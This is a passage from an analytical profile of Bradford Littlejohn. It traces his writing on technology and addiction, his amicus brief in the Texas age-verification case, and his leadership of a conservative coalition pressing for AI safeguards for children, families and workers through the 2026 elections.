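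The authors apply this to almost the whole of life. IVF produces a child without treating whatever made the couple infertile. Social media offers company and leaves teenagers lonelier. Pornography satisfies sexual desire without the work of a relationship. They also count gender surgery and assisted suicide as hacks, along with the attempt to live for ever. On medicine they rely on Oliver O'Donovan, who supervised Littlejohn's thesis and who argued that doctors should not do everything that patients ask for. Their contrast between children "begotten" and "made" recalls the title of O'Donovan's 1984 book *Begotten or Made?*

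The argument depends mainly on long-term harm, since insulin injections bypass the pancreas and nobody wants to discourage them. The evidence of harm is overwhelming for opioids and much more disputed for social media. For reproductive technology, the paper describes the "ultimate risk" as one to our view of humanity, not to individual women. That is a serious moral claim, but it differs in kind from a claim about addiction, so someone can accept the case against oxycodone without accepting the case against IVF.

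Their economic argument is easier to agree with. Textbook economists assume that buyers know what is good for them and act on it. This assumption fails for addiction, because a person who buys today harms himself later, which some economists call an "intrapersonal externality". It also fails for medicine, because doctors know far more than patients and can sell them treatments they do not need. Companies can then profit twice, from junk food and from Ozempic, or from pornography and from the software that blocks it.

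The authors do not want to stop innovation. They compare government to the Army Corps of Engineers, which cannot stop a river but can direct it. Their main example is President George W. Bush's refusal to fund research that destroyed new human embryos, after which scientists learned to make similar stem cells from adult tissue. The example proves less than they suggest, because Shinya Yamanaka, who shared a Nobel Prize for the breakthrough, did the work in Kyoto, where American funding rules did not apply.

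They finish with five proposals:

- Congress should reform Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from most liability for what their users post.
- States should require age checks and parental consent for addictive online content, including pornography sites, social media accounts and app stores.
- Businesses open to the public should not be allowed to make customers use a digital platform for an ordinary service such as parking, and the Education Department should review screen-based teaching.
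- Federal health agencies should put money into medicine that treats the causes of infertility.
- States should prohibit assisted suicide, and tax law should ease the burden on families who care for ageing parents at home.

Littlejohn wrote several columns supporting the first two. In one, he asked lawmakers to update the internet's legal framework, and in another, he welcomed a court ruling against TikTok's claim to immunity.

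### *Called to Freedom*

On 15 January 2025, twelve days before the New Atlantis essay came out, B&H Academic published Littlejohn's *Called to Freedom: Retrieving Christian Liberty in an Age of License*. In the December newsletter, Littlejohn outlined the book's main distinction between spiritual, moral and political liberty. He argues that moral and political liberty depend on and shape each other, and that only a spiritually free people can keep either for long.

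The book was published on the day the Supreme Court heard a case about online pornography, and Littlejohn wrote that he had been thinking a lot about the connection. The book uses pornography as a classic example of a maxim he takes from Plato, that extreme freedom leads to extreme slavery. A man with unlimited access to pornography may end up unable to stop looking at it. Littlejohn sees this as closer to the old vice of curiosity than to lust in the strict sense. In his view, it is the same restless search for something new that keeps people scrolling through the news, with sexual desire added.

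This is the clearest link he draws in these years between his theology of freedom and a question of digital policy. It depends on what he calls moral liberty, and on the idea that someone can lose control of himself by doing whatever he likes. It does not come directly from the Reformation doctrine of Christian liberty, which is about conscience. Many secular people would agree with his idea of self-control but might still doubt that the remedy is for the state to make adults prove their age, which was the question before the Court.

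### The Supreme Court case on age verification

A Texas law, H.B. 1181, required websites to verify users' ages before giving them access if more than a third of the sites' material was sexual content harmful to minors. The Free Speech Coalition, which represents the adult industry, sued the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton. It relied on *Ashcroft v. ACLU*, a 2004 decision in which the Supreme Court blocked a federal law partly because parents could install filters instead, restricting adults' speech less.

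Littlejohn and Morell were amici curiae in the case, meaning they were not parties but offered the court information or arguments. Two EPPC lawyers filed their brief for them on 22 November 2024, and the docket in SCOTUSblog's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* lists 26 amicus briefs from that day. EPPC (2024) said the brief drew on Morell's advocacy and on Littlejohn's scholarship about the roles of parents and government.

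Morell and Littlejohn (2024), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Clare Morell and Bradford Littlejohn*, argue that the Court's 2004 view of filters dates from a time when children went online on family desktop computers. Children now have smartphones, and filters have not kept up. Many filters block sites by address, so a child can open a saved copy of a blocked page on Archive.org. Apps such as Snapchat have built-in browsers that most filters cannot reach, and a child can get from Snapchat to Pornhub in five clicks. Two filters on one phone may also conflict, because each must route traffic through its own private network and a phone can use only one at a time. Setting up Apple's built-in controls takes seventeen steps, and Apple took three years to fix a bug that let children get around them.

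Even with a perfect filter on their own phone, a child could still see pornography on a classmate's. Among teenagers who had come across pornography by accident, 29% said it was through a friend or classmate. Morell and Littlejohn conclude that Texas has an interest in protecting every child, including those whose parents do nothing. This is the best part of the brief because it holds even if filters work well. They are less careful about age checks. They describe how children get around filters with VPNs, services that disguise a user's location, but they do not mention that VPNs can also get a Texan teenager past a Texas age check.

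Littlejohn had planned to attend the argument on 15 January. A caption in the newsletter he now shares with Morell, listed in Reletter's *Commonwealth Dispatches*, describes "rallying" in the cold outside the Court that day. On 27 June 2025 the Court upheld the law six to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that it burdened adults' protected speech only incidentally, so the Court applied intermediate scrutiny, a moderately demanding test, which the law passed. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the law regulated speech because of its content and should face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test. The Barbed Wire's *Supreme Court Ruling on Texas Porn Case* reported that she asked whether Texas had chosen the least restrictive way to keep children out while letting adults in.

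Critics of the ruling worried mostly about those adults. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, said age checks would block people from lawful speech, end their anonymity and put their personal data at risk. There was already some sign that adults would stay away. TechFreedom's *Age Verification Violates First Amendment Law*, published before the ruling, cited one site's figure that only 3% of visitors completed the check.

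Littlejohn and his co-authors briefly answer such objections in the New Atlantis essay. They point out that shops must check customers' ages before selling them addictive products, while most websites have needed only a button that says "I am over 18". They add that advances in cryptography are making online checks easier. In WORLD's *States can make porn sites check IDs*, Bob Corn-Revere, a lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, rejected the comparison with shops. He said that age checks have a "wildly different" effect online because websites are prone to data breaches.

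Corn-Revere has the stronger argument as long as websites collect identity documents. A shop assistant glances at a driving licence and hands it back, whereas a website may keep a copy. Cryptography could answer much of the objection by letting people prove their age without giving their name, but only if the law requires it. In *Supreme Court Rules that Government Can Impose Age Verification Requirements* (2025), EPIC regretted that the Court had done too little to push legislatures towards such a requirement. Morell and Littlejohn had told the justices that Texas respected the First Amendment, but they said almost nothing about adults' privacy.

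The victory was also narrower than the policy Littlejohn wanted. Calvert (2025), in *Understanding Why the Supreme Court's Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, stressed that the decision concerned adult websites and warned against extending it to social media. Federal courts have repeatedly struck down age-check and parental-consent laws for social media, according to Truth on the Market's *Carding the Internet Still Isn't Constitutional*, and by the end of 2025 lawmakers had turned to app stores. Littlejohn was already interested in app stores by December 2024, when he wrote about a mother who was suing Mattel because the box of a *Wicked* doll had mistakenly directed her daughter to a pornographic website. He thought Mattel probably deserved the lawsuit but found it strange that nobody was suing Apple, which had sold the mother the device.

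## American Compass and the campaign for AI safeguards since 2025

Littlejohn left EPPC in 2025 and by the middle of that year was director of programs and education at American Compass. Oren Cass, domestic policy director for Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign, founded the think tank in 2020, according to the Karsh Institute. Griswold (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Griswold*, told a Senate subcommittee that the ultimate purpose of an economy is human flourishing and that American Compass wants economic policy to give more weight to family, community and industry.

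Many American conservatives dislike this programme. Cass supports labour unions and has criticised fellow conservatives for putting tax cuts first, and American Compass wants tighter regulation of corporations, particularly banks, according to InfluenceWatch's *American Compass*. In The Hill's *This small but influential think tank is charting a controversial course*, David McIntosh of the Club for Growth, which campaigns for low taxes, accused Cass of having "far-left benefactors". InfluenceWatch names two funders that critics on the right object to, the Omidyar Network Fund and the Hewlett Foundation. American Compass still has access to senior Republicans. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Josh Hawley spoke at its gala in June 2026, where Hawley discussed AI.

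At the start of December 2026, American Compass' *Our Mission* still listed Littlejohn on staff, by then as program director and policy advisor. It also listed Clare Morell and Emma Waters, who wrote *Stop Hacking Humans* with him, among the think tank's outside advisors, so he kept ties to both after changing employers.

### From a children's declaration to the moratorium fight

In May 2025, Littlejohn was among the representatives of more than 50 organisations, from left and right, who signed the National Declaration on AI and Kids' Safety. Lucas (2025), in *Coalition Calls for Lawmakers, Tech Industry to Make AI Safer for Kids*, reported that the declaration described chatbots drawing minors into sexually suggestive conversations, adult content and talk of suicide, and warned of serious risks to privacy. The signatories proposed five guidelines to Congress and the industry for AI products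 aimed at children.

The declaration was narrower than Littlejohn's complaint about chatbots. In his 2024 column, he had also worried about adults and about what artificial companionship does to people who use it willingly. It was easier to build a coalition around child safety, because people who disagree about human nature can still agree that a chatbot should not discuss suicide with a twelve-year-old. In WORLD, he also asked Congress to end the technology companies' "special privileges" on product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm their products cause.

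Meanwhile, the House passed a version of President Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, a newsletter post from spring 2026, Littlejohn recalls that a sizeable share of the few conservatives working on AI policy joined a Signal group to fight it. He was angry mainly because Congress proposed to cancel state laws without replacing them with federal ones. Early on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

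Littlejohn calls his friends a "motley band of Davids" and claims a "non-trivial role" for them. They may well have helped persuade Republican senators, but a vote of 99 to 1 means opposition went far beyond one conservative chat group. Littlejohn also credits a bipartisan coalition.

The group, which Littlejohn was by then calling the Conservative AI Policy Coalition, met in early September to prepare for another attempt. It settled on the slogan "no preemption without protection", referring to Congress's power to override state law. The members would accept a national AI rule if it contained solid protections for families, workers and communities. Until Congress passed one, they would push for state laws, starting with age limits on AI companions, which are chatbots marketed as friends or partners.

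### The quarrel on the right

Littlejohn described the wider dispute that month in WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*. He begins with two events in Washington on the same day. At a White House dinner, two dozen technology executives competed to flatter Trump, who sat next to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Hawley had just attacked their industry a few blocks away at the National Conservatism Conference. He said AI was further entrenching the world's most powerful people, and he accused Silicon Valley of transhumanism, the hope of using technology to take people beyond ordinary human limits. Another speaker, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, called AI developers traitors to their nation and their species.

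Littlejohn is more careful than Miller. He points out that someone can reject the industry's ideology, as Hawley did, or its business model, as the AI entrepreneur Tim Estes did at the same conference, without rejecting the technology. He considers "AI is just a tool" a tired cliché, but he believes that people can steer AI "for now", and that politics exists to choose the direction and hold to it.

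The distinction is useful because legislators can change a business model by making companies liable for harm or by setting age limits, but they can do very little about what an executive believes about humanity's future. Littlejohn does not draw this conclusion in the essay, and he names no bill that he wants passed.

Littlejohn borrows his broader framework from Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, who had borrowed it from Karl Polanyi. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Polanyi argued that when markets spread into new parts of life, society moves to protect itself, and he called the pair a "double movement". Toscano wanted the Trump administration to bring both sides into government and make them negotiate. Littlejohn saw a hopeful sign in Melania Trump, who had told executives to treat AI as they would their own children, with "watchful guidance", though he added that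 children's interests must come far above AI's. Toscano flatters his own side a little by describing the defenders of the family as mobilising spontaneously, since several of them, including Toscano, worked at think tanks.

Littlejohn has written two essays for Mere Orthodoxy about AI and its users. In "A Helper Corresponding to Him", whose title echoes the creation of Eve in Genesis, he asks what people assume about human beings when they turn to language models for emotional support. "One Tool to Rule Them All" opens with Thoreau's line that men "have become the tools of their tools". This suggests why he dislikes the cliché about tools, which ignores how a tool changes its owner's habits. Neither worry is easy to address through the coalition's programme, since an age limit on AI companions, for example, would still let adults confide in them.

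### The case for light regulation

Many conservatives think such rules will do more harm than good. Fortune (2025) reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had supported the moratorium, was backing a new political fund called Leading the Future. Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, warned that with the wrong policies America would risk "ceding the future of AI" along with its economic strength and national security. David Sacks, Trump's technology adviser, said a reversal of investment in AI could set off a recession, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. In the same article, Toscano replied that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because it came from a representative of Big Tech.

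Opponents of state laws also object on practical grounds that a company selling one product across the country may have to satisfy fifty legislatures. Alliance for the Future's *AFTF Applauds the National Policy Framework for AI* asked for a single national policy for this reason. (The group is separate from Littlejohn's, despite the similar name.) Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, adds another argument from this camp, that regulation entrenches the leading companies because start-ups often cannot afford the lawyers that large firms can.

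Some critics also suspect the motives behind the laws. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) traced AI safety bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah to lobbying by two non-profits, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. Encode's founder had said in 2023 that most of its money came from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, the liberal billionaire whose network has also funded American Compass. The article does not mention Littlejohn. The shared donor gives opponents an easy way to tell Republican legislators that conservative support for regulation is not really conservative, though it has no bearing on whether the bills are good.

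Littlejohn's main reply is that the industry has posed a false choice between supporting and opposing innovation. He argues that government can steer innovation without stopping it, and he repeats the river comparison from *Stop Hacking Humans*. He also has a good answer on the fifty legislatures. Under the slogan "No preemption without protection," a national standard is acceptable in principle, depending on what it contains, and the supporters of the 2025 moratorium had no such standard to offer. The slogan doesn't specify how much protection would be enough, and his coalition would have to agree on that before it could accept a bill.

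Littlejohn is less convincing on China. In the newsletter he responds to the argument mostly by joking about the industry, though he agrees that America must lead on AI and guard its "digital borders" against foreign adversaries. His ally Estes does address the argument in Alliance for Better Future's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards*, arguing that America will win the race only with trustworthy AI.

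A better reply to the argument about competition with China would consider each measure separately. Keeping children away from romantic chatbots would hardly slow military or scientific research, so competition is a poor reason to oppose it. It is a stronger reason to oppose rules that affect how companies build their most capable models or how quickly employers can automate work. Littlejohn's allies also want to influence automation, and he has not said how much of a slowdown he would accept for that influence.

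### The Alliance for a Better Future

The coalition soon needed more than a Signal group, so Littlejohn and others planned the Alliance for a Better Future with Estes. It launched on 23 March 2026 with Estes as chairman and Janet Kelly as chief executive. Littlejohn chairs its policy council, which has representatives from nine organisations, including the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies, the Family Policy Alliance, the American Principles Project and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation.

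The alliance planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) said the money would pay for federal and state lobbying and for advertisements featuring parents, creators and workers, but named no donors. Fox News described the alliance as building on earlier fights over children's safety online.

The alliance's agenda has three parts. In the first, which is mainly about children, it wants to hold companies accountable to families, put parents in charge and have classroom software designed for learning instead of "engagement". In the second, on work, it objects to companies asking employees and artists to train their own replacements, and it wants incentives for AI that adds to human skill. In the third, "American AI the American Way", it asks for democratic control of the technology and for decisions to stay with states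 and local bodies where possible.

This goes beyond the family movement's usual concerns, but most of it is still about harm that people can already see. In Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that favours caution, divides AI sceptics' worries into acute harms and long-term threats to human existence. Littlejohn's group works mostly on acute harms and comes nearest to the long-term threats when it asks whether Americans will "cede power to forces beyond democratic control".

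The White House had published its own national framework for AI three days before the launch. Mitchell (2026) reported that the framework called for measures to protect children but did not go far enough for many child safety advocates. In her launch statement, Kelly accused technology companies of seeking "regulatory and legal amnesty" and an end to state protections. Blaming the companies was probably sensible for a group that needed a Republican administration to change its mind.

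The alliance also released a poll by OnMessage Public Strategies, in which 83% of voters were concerned about the development of AI and 81% supported government guardrails to protect consumers and children. The alliance had commissioned the poll for its own campaign, and few people would oppose "guardrails." The results suggest broad unease, but they are much weaker evidence of whether voters would accept slower growth or an age check on their own accounts in exchange for these protections.

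Two weeks after the launch, Littlejohn wrote that he could "step back" to his job at American Compass, which had supported his work on the alliance, while continuing to chair the council. He hoped to return to writing about how to preserve human agency.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Kelly (2026) continued the public argument in *AI that works for Americans*, published in September. She wrote that after fifteen years of social media competing for people's attention, AI feels like one more technology nobody asked for. In her Washington Examiner article, she said that entrepreneurs deserve rewards for taking risks, but the people with the most to gain immediately are seldom the best stewards of policy.

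The alliance's name then appeared in accounts of that autumn's election spending. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that a conservative AI group called Alliance for a Better Future spent just over $1 million on Mike Rogers in the Michigan Senate race, $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine and $171,000 on Ashley Hinson in Iowa. It also bought an advertisement supporting Roger Marshall in Kansas, and all four Republican candidates lost.

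The group behind the Kansas advertisement is probably Littlejohn's organisation, since the name and the party both match. But the advertisement promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". Gage calls the group "pro-AI" and lists it as an ally of Leading the Future, the fund that Andreessen Horowitz helped to start. Littlejohn had presented the alliance as a response to this sort of money.

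The two descriptions may conflict less than they appear to. A conservative group can want Republicans to write the rules for AI and still fear what Democrats would write, and Littlejohn has always said that he favours innovation. But an advertisement that presents regulation as a threat does little to help a campaign for more regulation. In Kansas, the advertisement also put the alliance on the opposite side from Tomorrow Together, a Democratic-led fund that attacks the AI industry's influence and had targeted Marshall.

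The defeats are poor evidence of what voters think of AI, since Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in the same election. Local ballot measures on data centres are better evidence because voters were not choosing between party candidates. Gage counts 41 measures in ten states, and voters went against the industry in 40 of them. These results support the alliance's claim that the public is uneasy, especially its complaint that technology companies push their costs onto the communities around them. They are less relevant to chatbots and children, the issue that first united Littlejohn's coalition.
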